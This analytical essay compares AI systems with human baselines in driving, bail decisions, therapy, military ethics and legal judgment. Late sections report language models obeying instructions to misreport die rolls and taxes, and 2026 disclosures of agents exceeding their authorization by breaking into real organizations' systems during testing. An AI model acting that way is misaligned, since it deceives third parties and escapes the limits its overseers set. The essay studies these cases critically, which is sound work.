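Waymo's cars did not use freeways in the IIHS study period, so the researchers removed freeways from the human figures. Even so, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes on slow roads hurt fewer people, but city streets have more junctions and pedestrians, and human crash rates per mile tend to be higher there. The researchers had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell how much this difference in roads helped or hurt Waymo in the comparison.

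Waymo's safety record also doesn't show how well its cars will drive in new places. The company expanded to freeways after the study period, then paused that service in May 2026 to fix how the cars handled construction sites. The cities in its data get almost no snow.

Waymo also has an advantage in injury comparisons because some of its cars are empty. A car driven by a person always has someone inside who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good reply because it suggests that the cars avoid violent collisions and that empty seats aren't the main reason injury crashes fell.

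Empty miles raise Waymo's injury rate per mile with a passenger. Nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If that were true everywhere, Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, roughly a third of the human rate per mile. Extra travel would cancel an 82% reduction only if Waymo's cars drove more than five times as far as the people they replaced. Waymo's own page puts the break-even point too low, at 80% more travel.

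Some wrongs don't appear in any of these numbers. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars have done, isn't counted unless it hits someone. Koopman, quoted in Infobae, warns that a company's safety totals can serve as publicity that plays down odd failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

### The average driver and the careful one

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this baseline because it shows the effect on the roads as they are. Teoh and his co-authors agree that the comparison is legitimate, but point out that it measures how people drive, rather than how well a person could drive, and that beating this baseline does not make a car "safe".

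Critics cited by Infobae add that the average human drives an older car, so a comparison with a new vehicle full of sensors mostly proves the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re, provides some evidence against this. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall population of vehicles and 90% fewer than models from 2018 to 2021. Newer cars are safer, but apparently not by enough to explain the gap.

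In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association of American state road-safety officials, complains that we have expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the human record. In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles under which approved vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard above the average driver but short of flawless.

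Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* (Clinch and Chamberlayne) explains that this is a higher standard than that of an average driver, who may be tired or distracted. The Act also aims for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them, so it uses two baselines. A car that was safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one would reduce deaths and still fail to meet the Act's standard.

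It is hard to say whether Waymo is safer than a careful human driver, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. The IIHS figures allow a rough comparison. Human drivers had 2.82 two-vehicle crashes per million miles. If one of the two drivers is to blame each time, someone who never caused a crash would still be in about 1.4 per million miles, because other people would hit her. Waymo's rate was 1.02. A careful driver also avoids some of the crashes that others would cause, so her true rate may be lower than 1.4, but this is a much stronger result than beating an average that includes drunk drivers.

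The British government plans to assess automated vehicles against principles, not a crash rate. Its June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten draft principles covering behavior such as predicting hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to emergency services. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports the higher standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, and notes that Parliament must still approve the final text. Two of the principles are relevant to Waymo's evidence, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. Any comparison with human drivers must come from similar places and be representative of Great Britain, so figures from Phoenix would be weak evidence. The cars also must not add disproportionately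 to the risk of any one group of road users.

Waymo's data on crashes with cyclists and pedestrians have improved with mileage. The IIHS team counted three crashes with cyclists. That rate was slightly above the human one, but three crashes are far too few to judge by. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65, and 7 with pedestrians, where they would have had 93.

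The British standard is stricter than "better than average", but a real technology may already be able to meet it, so requiring it isn't a nirvana fallacy.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A car crash leaves a record whether a person or software was driving, but a judge's mistake may not. After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail, based partly on predicting whether he will miss his court date or commit another crime. Software can make the same prediction from his criminal record and the charge.

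To compare the two, a researcher needs to know how each defendant would have behaved if released. Court records show this for the people the judge released, but it can't be known for the people she jailed. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases a human selected.

The gap matters mainly because judges do not jail people at random. For example, a judge might jail a defendant for shouting threats in the courtroom. His file shows a minor charge and a clean record, like the files of many people who were released and caused no trouble. An algorithm given only the file recommends release. If a researcher assumes the defendant would have behaved like those people, the algorithm appears to have corrected the judge's error, even though it had less information than she did.

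In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) partly solved this problem using data on more than 700,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so judges saw similar defendants, but some judges were much more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of every 100 similar defendants. Court records show which of the released defendants missed court. The researchers can have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well, then count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. If fewer did than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

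The algorithm chose better than the judges did. The judges also released nearly half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56% of those released then missed court.

The study's best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7%, from about 113 to 85 for every 1,000 defendants. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. These figures rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based mainly on similar people whom judges did release. The comparison between lenient and strict judges supports the claim that an algorithm can choose which additional defendants to jail, but it cannot directly test the release of people whom even the lenient judges would have jailed.

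The baseline here is unusually good because it consists of the judges the system would have replaced. The main thing the comparison leaves out is the purpose of the decision. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so counting missed court dates made sense there. A judge elsewhere might care more about violence, or about a defendant who would lose his job and his children if jailed. The researchers found that violent crime and racial disparities need not get worse under their rule, but whether a system's errors fall equally on different groups is a separate dispute.

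### What judges did with the scores

No court let the New York algorithm make its decisions. In practice, courts give judges a risk score and leave the decision to them. A judge using a score is a different system from an algorithm deciding alone, and it has its own track record.

Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Supporters had promised that it would reduce the number of people in jail without harming public safety. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases there. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial increased.

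In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge a risk score in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2023) found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the score had little effect on the judge's decisions or the defendants' behavior. Using data from the same trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions less accurate. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

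This result is compatible with the New York one because the systems were different, and the claim that algorithms predict better than judges is too general to be true or false. The New York algorithm learned complicated patterns from hundreds of thousands of cases, and it beat New York's judges in a simulation. The simpler Wisconsin score adds up points for a handful of facts, such as the defendant's age and past missed court dates, and it failed to beat a court there.

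*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how judges perform when they override an algorithm's advice. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, partly because they used relevant information it lacked. A court that forced this 10% to follow the algorithm would get worse decisions from them.

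Opponents of the bar can argue that the overrides prove human judges waste good predictions, but the remedy would be to take the decision away from judges, which few lawmakers have proposed. If a court intends to keep the judge in charge, the right comparison is between a judge with a score and a judge without one. Evidence from Kentucky and Wisconsin shows little or no gain from adding the score, so delaying its use would have forgone little benefit.

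### A chatbot compared with a waiting list

Many people with depression or anxiety have no therapist. The Dartmouth College researchers who built Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, say the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Opponents of the bar have a strong case here, as they do with the clinic that has no trained staff at night.

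Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or join a waiting list (104 people). After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

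Dartmouth's announcement said that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, but that includes improvement people would have made anyway. The waiting group improved by roughly half as much without treatment, so about half the fall is a fair estimate of what Therabot added. Even this may be too high. *Waiting List May Be a Nocebo Condition in Psychotherapy Trials* (Furukawa, Noma, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) pooled earlier depression trials and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who received no treatment. Someone who expects help next month may put off other ways of getting better. The estimate may also be inflated because participants in the Therabot trial knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms.

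During the trial, staff read Therabot's conversations and intervened 28 times for 106 users. They stepped in 15 times because they were worried about a participant's safety, for example after someone mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something unsuitable that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need about 260,000 interventions, and a company that left out the staff would be selling something the trial had not tested.

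### A chatbot compared with a therapist

Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues (2025) used a much harder baseline in *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*. They used professional guidelines to list what good therapy involves, then wrote messages from people showing signs of delusions, mania, obsessive thoughts or suicidal intent, which a therapist should handle carefully. In one, a person who has just lost a job asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 meters, and some chatbots answered by naming bridges.

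Sixteen licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time on the same test, while the language models averaged below 80% and commercial therapy chatbots about 50%. The models also expressed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression, for instance when the researchers asked how willing they would be to work closely with such a person.

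The test's limits favor the therapists. It used messages that are easy to get wrong, which most conversations with a therapist don't involve. It scored single replies rather than whether patients recovered. Better models have since replaced the ones tested, but a newer model would need to pass the same test before anyone could say it had solved the problem.

Spytska (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones to either a chatbot called Friend or three hours of human therapy a week. Anxiety fell by 45% with the therapists and 30% with the chatbot on one standard scale, and by 50% and 35% on another. Most patients get far less than three hours of therapy a week, so the trial probably overstates what they would lose by using a chatbot instead of ordinary therapy.

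These findings don't conflict with Therabot's, because that trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list rather than with therapists. Someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist would do well to accept a supervised chatbot, but replacing a good therapist with one would be unwise. The harder case is a clinic that has therapists but finds the chatbot cheaper. It could cite the trial to justify offering the chatbot to people on its waiting list, then stop hiring therapists. After a few years the chatbot would be replacing therapists, though the trial had only shown that it was better than waiting.

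### The Illinois law

Illinois lawmakers chose the therapist as the baseline for AI therapy. In August 2025 Governor Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for keeping notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, or make treatment decisions by itself.

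The results of Moore and her co-authors or Spytska make the law easy to defend for patients who would otherwise see a therapist. But for patients who would otherwise see nobody, the law supplies no therapist and seems to rule out the kind of treatment that the Therabot trial supports. The ban on therapeutic communication applies even when a licensed professional is in charge.

The law also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and people in Illinois can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot whose maker doesn't claim it provides therapy. For many of them, that is the real alternative to a purpose-built system. The Therabot trial used a waiting list as its control, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of chatbot compare. That comparison should matter to a lawmaker who worries about chatbots missing a suicidal message, since the law may push people from a monitored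 chatbot toward an unmonitored one.

A licensing rule could allow a chatbot that has produced better results than a waiting list in a trial, with staff monitoring, for patients whom no therapist can see within a set number of weeks, and keep the ban for everyone else. Checking who qualifies would add work, and clinics would have an incentive to let their waiting lists grow.

### Where the premise holds

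There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are already safer than the average driver in the cities where they operate, though so far only for injuries and not for deaths. They are probably safer than a careful driver too, but these findings do not extend to other companies' cars. In a simulation, one bail algorithm outperformed New York's judges, but courts that gave judges a simpler score saw little improvement. A monitored therapy chatbot is better than being on a waiting list but worse than a therapist.

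Anyone who cites one of these results against the requirement therefore has to show that the proposed system is the one researchers tested, and that the people it would serve would otherwise get the alternative it was compared with. Waymo comes closest to meeting both conditions, because a passenger who can't get a driverless taxi will usually travel in a car driven by a human.

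## Comparing the ethical conduct of machines and people

Crash rates, missed court dates and depression scores can show that an AI system gets better results than people do. The argument against requiring better-than-human ethics also needs evidence of how AI systems and people compare when they are under pressure to lie, favor a friend or hurt a stranger.

Roboticists who work on weapons faced this question well before chatbots were common. In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a professor at Georgia Tech, wrote a 117-page report for the US Army on how to build a robot that would use lethal force ethically. The security writer Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, called the report fascinating. Arkin described it as very preliminary.

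### Arkin's robots

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that robots in battle "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he doesn't expect them to be perfectly ethical. Like Demsetz, he compares a new option with the one already in use. He thinks that if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, their remaining faults would not be a reason to give them up.

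Some of Arkin's reasons concern accuracy. Robots may have better sensors than human eyes and may combine reports from many sources faster than a soldier can. They may also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of bending new information to fit what one already believes. Arkin thinks this habit played a part in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner.

His other reasons concern moral reliability. A frightened soldier may shoot first, but a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target. Its designers can leave out the anger that leads soldiers to take revenge. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their abuses, which might deter some of them.

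Arkin said it was too early to tell whether any of this would work. Engineers still had to turn the laws of war into instructions that a machine could apply in real time, and build sensors and software that could tell fighters from civilians. He has since said that he is not averse to a ban if robots can't reduce civilian casualties.

### The soldiers in the comparison

For his human baseline, Arkin relied heavily on an Army mental health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. About 10% said they had damaged property or hit or kicked a noncombatant when it wasn't necessary. Arkin also reports how many agreed with various statements:

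| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade.

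Even these numbers are uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44%, not 55%, as the share of soldiers in the same survey who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. The two tabulations may treat unanswered questions differently.

Most of the survey also measured opinions. Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that the troops who had these thoughts had not acted on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That seems to conflict with the 10% who admitted mistreating people or property. But she was right that approving of torture in a questionnaire is different from committing it.

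Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horrors of battle, even after training. Warner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers in Iraq spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* with their troops. In one brigade, 13.6% of the 397 soldiers surveyed before the training said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property. Three months after the training, 5.0% of 421 soldiers said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%.

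The researchers had no untrained group for comparison, and the training may have taught soldiers which answers the Army wanted. Still, soldiers' conduct can probably improve with little training. A robot that behaved more ethically than the soldiers of 2006 might not behave more ethically than the same soldiers after an hour of training. Similarly, self-driving cars have to be compared with safer roads as well as with today's drivers.

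### Sharkey's thermostat

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objects to calling a robot ethical at all. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he describes a care home owner who saves money by turning down the heating until the residents get hypothermia. The law then forces him to install a thermostat that keeps the rooms at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, or accuse it of wrongdoing if someone changed the setting. The people who install and set it make the moral decisions.

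Sharkey makes fun of the way soldiers talk about robots. Gordon Johnson, a military official, once praised robots because they don't get hungry, aren't afraid and don't forget their orders. Sharkey replies that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine.

Arkin could drop the word "ethical" and keep most of his case. He could say that an army that uses robots will kill fewer civilians unlawfully, which would be just as good a reason to build them. The thermostat example is a more serious problem for him as a point about reliability. A thermostat protects the residents only as long as nobody changes the setting, so anyone who compares it with a human caretaker should also ask what each of them does when the owner wants the heating off.

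Sharkey also objects that robots can't tell civilians from combatants as well as soldiers can. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radar, checks whether a signal is friendly, but it can't tell whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Sharkey says Arkin's software wouldn't help, because it depends on information from other systems that haven't been built yet.

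Machine vision has improved greatly since 2012, so the part of this objection about cameras is now weaker, but the part about context has held up better. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that in many war zones men carry guns as a matter of honor, and that a tank may be sitting in a playground for children to climb on. A machine that recognizes the gun or the tank must still judge from context whether it has found a legitimate target.

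Sparrow is more sympathetic to Arkin than Sharkey is. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet the ethical requirements for choosing targets in some narrow settings, though probably not against insurgents or infantry in cities for the foreseeable future. He also says Arkin's argument depends crucially on using the human soldier as the standard. In his view, anyone who says robots may kill as long as they choose targets better than people typically do is assuming a controversial moral theory in which results decide what is right.

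### What a fair test requires

To find out whether a hospital's sepsis system behaves more ethically than its nurses, a researcher would have to give both the same job, the same patients, and the same reason to do wrong, such as a manager's instruction to hold back warnings about unprofitable patients. She would then have to count the warnings each held back, rather than ask them what they would do.

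Machines and people have to be compared in the same situation because the situation affects conduct so much. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of unethical behavior, and that post-traumatic stress was not a significant predictor after accounting for combat. A robot that guarded quiet roads would look more ethical than an infantry company in heavy fighting, even if it would have done worse in the company's place.

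The hardest part of the comparison is matching the temptations, because people and machines go wrong for different reasons. A cash bonus may tempt a nurse but not a program, which may instead go wrong because its operator tells it to or because its training rewarded a score that it can raise by cheating. A fair test would therefore include every pressure that either will face on the job. It should credit Arkin's robot for having no anger, but it should also include pressures that a soldier might resist better than the robot.

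Arkin lists many reasons why armies kill civilians, including revenge and a wish to force a population into obedience or gain a strategic advantage. He says that such thinking is alien to AI and should remain so. But a commander can still think this way and order a robot to kill civilians, whereas some soldiers would refuse the order or report him. Arkin also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions. He takes this as a sign that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". Historians have disputed the study, but if it is right, it is also evidence of a reluctance to kill that a robot would not have.

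As far as possible, people should not know they are being tested, and the prompts given to models should not look like tests. A nurse behaves better in front of an inspector, and a model may behave better when a prompt looks like an exam.

### Scores on moral dilemmas

Research on machine ethics has mostly tested systems on moral dilemmas, which is easier than comparing their conduct with people's. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) described this as the most popular way to find out whether a system behaved ethically. Its main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a driverless car should spare when it is about to crash, for instance passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, people of high or low social status. The game had collected nearly 40 million data points by 2018, and some of its creators then proposed automating such decisions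 by adding up people's votes.

When researchers use these data as a test, a system scores higher the more closely its choices match those of the average player. As LaCroix says, this measures agreement with human opinion, not how ethical a decision is. Researchers therefore cannot use such a score to show that a system is more ethical than people, because the top score goes to a system that agrees with them completely. If most players preferred to save the rich, a system that disagreed would lose points.

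Another way to test a model is to ask what it would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The offender could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and the crimes ranged from shoving someone in a hallway to a beating that put the victim in the hospital. The researchers asked six language models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether "you" report it.

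All the models nearly always answered that reporting was right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. Their answers about their own conduct were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people.

This does not show that models are more upright than humans, because no model actually reported anyone, and the models also generated the predictions of human conduct used in the comparison. The only human participants were four annotators, who judged 80 of the scenarios. People also tend to give flattering answers when asked what they would do, and the soldiers in the Army survey may have overstated how many of them would report a comrade.

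### Paid to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) comes much closer to a fair test. It reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, someone sees the roll of a die and reports the number. Higher numbers earn more money, which gives them a reason to report a six whatever the die shows.

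Some participants reported their own die rolls, and about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they gave the machine explicit rules, about 75% were honest. When they only set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, honesty fell to between 12% and 16%. Setting a goal let people profit from false reports without explicitly telling the machine to make them.

In later studies, researchers gave human agents and language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions that other people had written in ordinary language. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, fewer than half of the human agents obeyed, while the models usually did. The models were also more obedient than the human agents in a second task, reporting income for tax. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, so the main difference was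 in how the agents responded.

The human and AI agents had the same task and instructions, and the researchers counted their actions. The test was limited because the sums were small and the human agents were paid participants, not accountants who could lose their licenses. The models are also old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' prompts. Prohibiting the specific kind of cheating worked better than a general reminder to be ethical, though it usually didn't stop all of the cheating. This partly supports Arkin, since a company can add a prohibition to every copy of a model in a day, faster than any army can retrain its soldiers.

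Whether the machine or the human comes out ahead depends on how often someone asks for something wrong. Suppose human clerks make mistakes in 2% of honest reports and go along with 40% of requests to cheat, while a machine makes mistakes in 0.1% of honest reports and goes along with 80% of requests to cheat. These are the false reports each would file:

| Share of requests that are dishonest | Clerks, per 1,000 reports | Machine, per 1,000 reports |
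|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 58 | 81 |

The machine does better than the clerks until about one request in 22 is dishonest, so which of them an audit finds more trustworthy depends on how honest the office is. Bringing in the machine can also make an office less honest, because people seem much more willing to cheat when they only have to set a goal. The table also counts an honest mistake the same as a fraud, which few people would do when judging clerks.

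### Judges who follow the law

In *Judge AI*, the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 American federal judges by giving it a case the judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant in a war crimes trial, and it came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either fitted the precedents or didn't.

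A sympathetic defendant swayed the judges in the experiment, but precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy for the defendant. Law students had responded the same way in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law should apply to a car accident. The model chose the legally correct answer every time, while 61 judges did so 52% of the time.

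The model does far better than the judges if the measure is following the law. There is a good moral case for using that measure in a courtroom, because judges promise to apply the law and a defendant shouldn't get a better result for being more likable. The judges might also have scored 52% without any moral reason for departing from the law, simply because they rushed through an imaginary case in which nobody would suffer.

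A test that marks every departure from the law as an error can't show whether any of them were wise. Legislators can't foresee every case, and part of a judge's job is to notice when a rule gives a result nobody intended. The 2026 whistleblowing prompts have the same problem. A model that says it would report a shove in a hallway, even when the offender is its own sibling, follows a rule more strictly than most people would, and many of them would think it worse for doing so.

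A system that applies good rules without exception may do the same with bad ones. The experiments on judges and on cheating used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that one tendency explains both. But it would not be surprising if a model that strictly applies the law also followed a tax cheat's instructions.

Some people who want to build moral machines see obedience as an advantage. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, writing in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and would blame the designers and builders if one did. Alejandro Rosas, in the same paper, would deny machines the freedom that people have to break moral norms out of self-interest. But the models that misreported die rolls were cheating for someone else's benefit, not out of self-interest.

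### Already nicer than people?

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes an optimistic case for machine ethics, arguing that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI. Its author is a pseudonymous blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organization. The argument is that evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, while developers build AI systems with moral aims, so there may be no fixed limit to how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could become. AI could also think better than people and decide much faster.

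The essay, published in June, describes AIs as "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". Its author would probably prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. The essay's evidence is that models asked about high-stakes questions give more reasonable answers than most people would. Online arguments about politics lend this some support. But a model can give a reasonable answer without facing the pressure that donors, rivals and allies put on a president making decisions.

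Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to hand over these decisions yet, and sets six conditions. The first is alignment, which here means strong evidence that an AI isn't scheming behind its good behavior. That evidence could come from research into the model's internal workings, or from consistently friendly behavior in important situations where the AI has the option to misbehave. The essay also asks for:

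- enough interest and skill in philosophy to find moral truths, including some that people don't accept;
- a willingness to go on revising its values;
- coherent preferences that change only for good reasons;
- the intelligence that the decisions require, which for most of them means immense superiority to humans;
- a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the high-stakes ones mostly in consultation with AI.

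These conditions are stricter than anything Arkin asked of a robot. An AI that met them could easily fail a dilemma test, because it would sometimes rightly disagree with the average player. The essay also concedes that current AIs don't have consistent and stable preferences. This weakens the claim that they are already nicer than people, because we don't usually call someone kind if her kindness depends on how we phrase the question.

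The essay also makes an opportunity cost argument. The author worries that steps to keep humans in charge for now will make a later handover to AI less likely, and thinks most of the future's value could depend on that handover. But the author is arguing for an eventual transfer of power to systems that don't exist yet, so the argument gives little support for releasing a present-day model sooner.

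The alignment condition is close to the fair test because it concerns what an AI does when it could do wrong. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which agents exceeded their authorization during testing, some by breaking into real organizations' systems, and OpenAI shelved a new model that did not reliably stay within its permitted scope.

These cases are good evidence that the condition has not been met, but they are not yet a comparison with people. A comparison would require hiring human security testers, giving them the same exercise with the same accidental way out, and counting how many took it. Even if the humans did no better, it would still be unclear whether ordinary human morality is good enough for a system with that much power.

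## Why a better record may not satisfy a moral standard

Suppose a bank's lending system makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers and is no easier for a dishonest manager to manipulate. An applicant it refuses may still have a moral complaint that a low error rate doesn't settle. The system's mistakes may all fall on people like her, nobody may be able to tell her why it refused her, or no one may be accountable for the mistake. She may also think that a system deciding for a whole country should be better than one ordinary loan officer. Opponents of requiring better-than-human ethics have an answer to each complaint, though, and some of the answers are good.

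### Errors that fall on one group

Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply for loans, 2,000 in each of five towns. The bank's staff wrongly refuse 100 of them, 20 in each town. An AI system wrongly refuses only 60, but they all live in the poorest town.

| Who decides | Wrongly refused in the poorest town | Wrongly refused in the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 (1%) | 80 (1%) | 100 |
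| System | 60 (3%) | 0 | 60 |
| Staff in the poorest town, system elsewhere | 20 (1%) | 0 | 20 |

An applicant who had to choose before learning where she would live would be better off choosing the system, since her risk of a wrongful refusal would fall from 1% to 0.6%. But people in the poorest town already know where they live, and the system triples their risk while removing everyone else's. A utilitarian would count 40 fewer wrongful refusals and accept the change. Many other people would side with the town, for the same reason that Koopman's school crossing example is disturbing.

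The bank could do better than either option by using the system in four towns and keeping its staff in the fifth, the poorest. It would then wrongly refuse only 20 people. Once someone has found them, errors concentrated in one place are easier to avoid than scattered ones, so an uneven spread of errors is often a reason to restrict a system rather than withhold it. The bank would have to keep paying loan officers in the poorest town, and the law would have to allow the split. If the errors fell on one race rather than one town, a separate procedure for that race would probably be illegal.

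A regulator might hope to avoid the problem by requiring a system to treat all groups equally, but for predictions about people, "equally" has at least two meanings. A risk score is calibrated if its ratings match what happens in every group. For example, of the people it rates at 60% in each group, 60% go on to do what it predicts. A score has equal error rates if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless people in each group and misses the same share of people who do what it predicts.

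These two kinds of equality usually conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 40% of group A and 28% of group B reoffend. A score places each defendant in a high-risk band, where 60% reoffend, or a low-risk band, where 20% do, and those percentages hold in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in the high-risk band | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk, but did not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
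| Low-risk, but reoffended | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, yet it is three times as likely to put a harmless defendant in the high-risk band if he belongs to group A.

Better engineering can't remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let h be the average score of those who reoffend, and l the average score of those who don't. In a calibrated score, the average over the whole group equals p, so p = p × h + (1 − p) × l, which rearranges to:

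> p × (1 − h) = (1 − p) × l

Suppose a risk score's predicted probabilities match the actual rates in two groups. If people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't, then the outcome must be equally common in both groups. The only exception is a score that predicts every case perfectly. Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the New York bail study, proved this with two colleagues in 2016.

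That year the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a secret commercial score that some American courts use, was biased against Black defendants, because it wrongly rated them high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that made it, answered that a given score meant much the same for both. Since the recorded rates of reoffending differed, both could be right. (Those rates came from arrests, which don't measure crime equally well in every neighborhood.)

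Requiring a score to be fair by both measures is a nirvana fallacy, because no imperfect predictor, including a human judge, can satisfy both when base rates differ. A regulator can still require a court to choose one measure and defend the choice in public.

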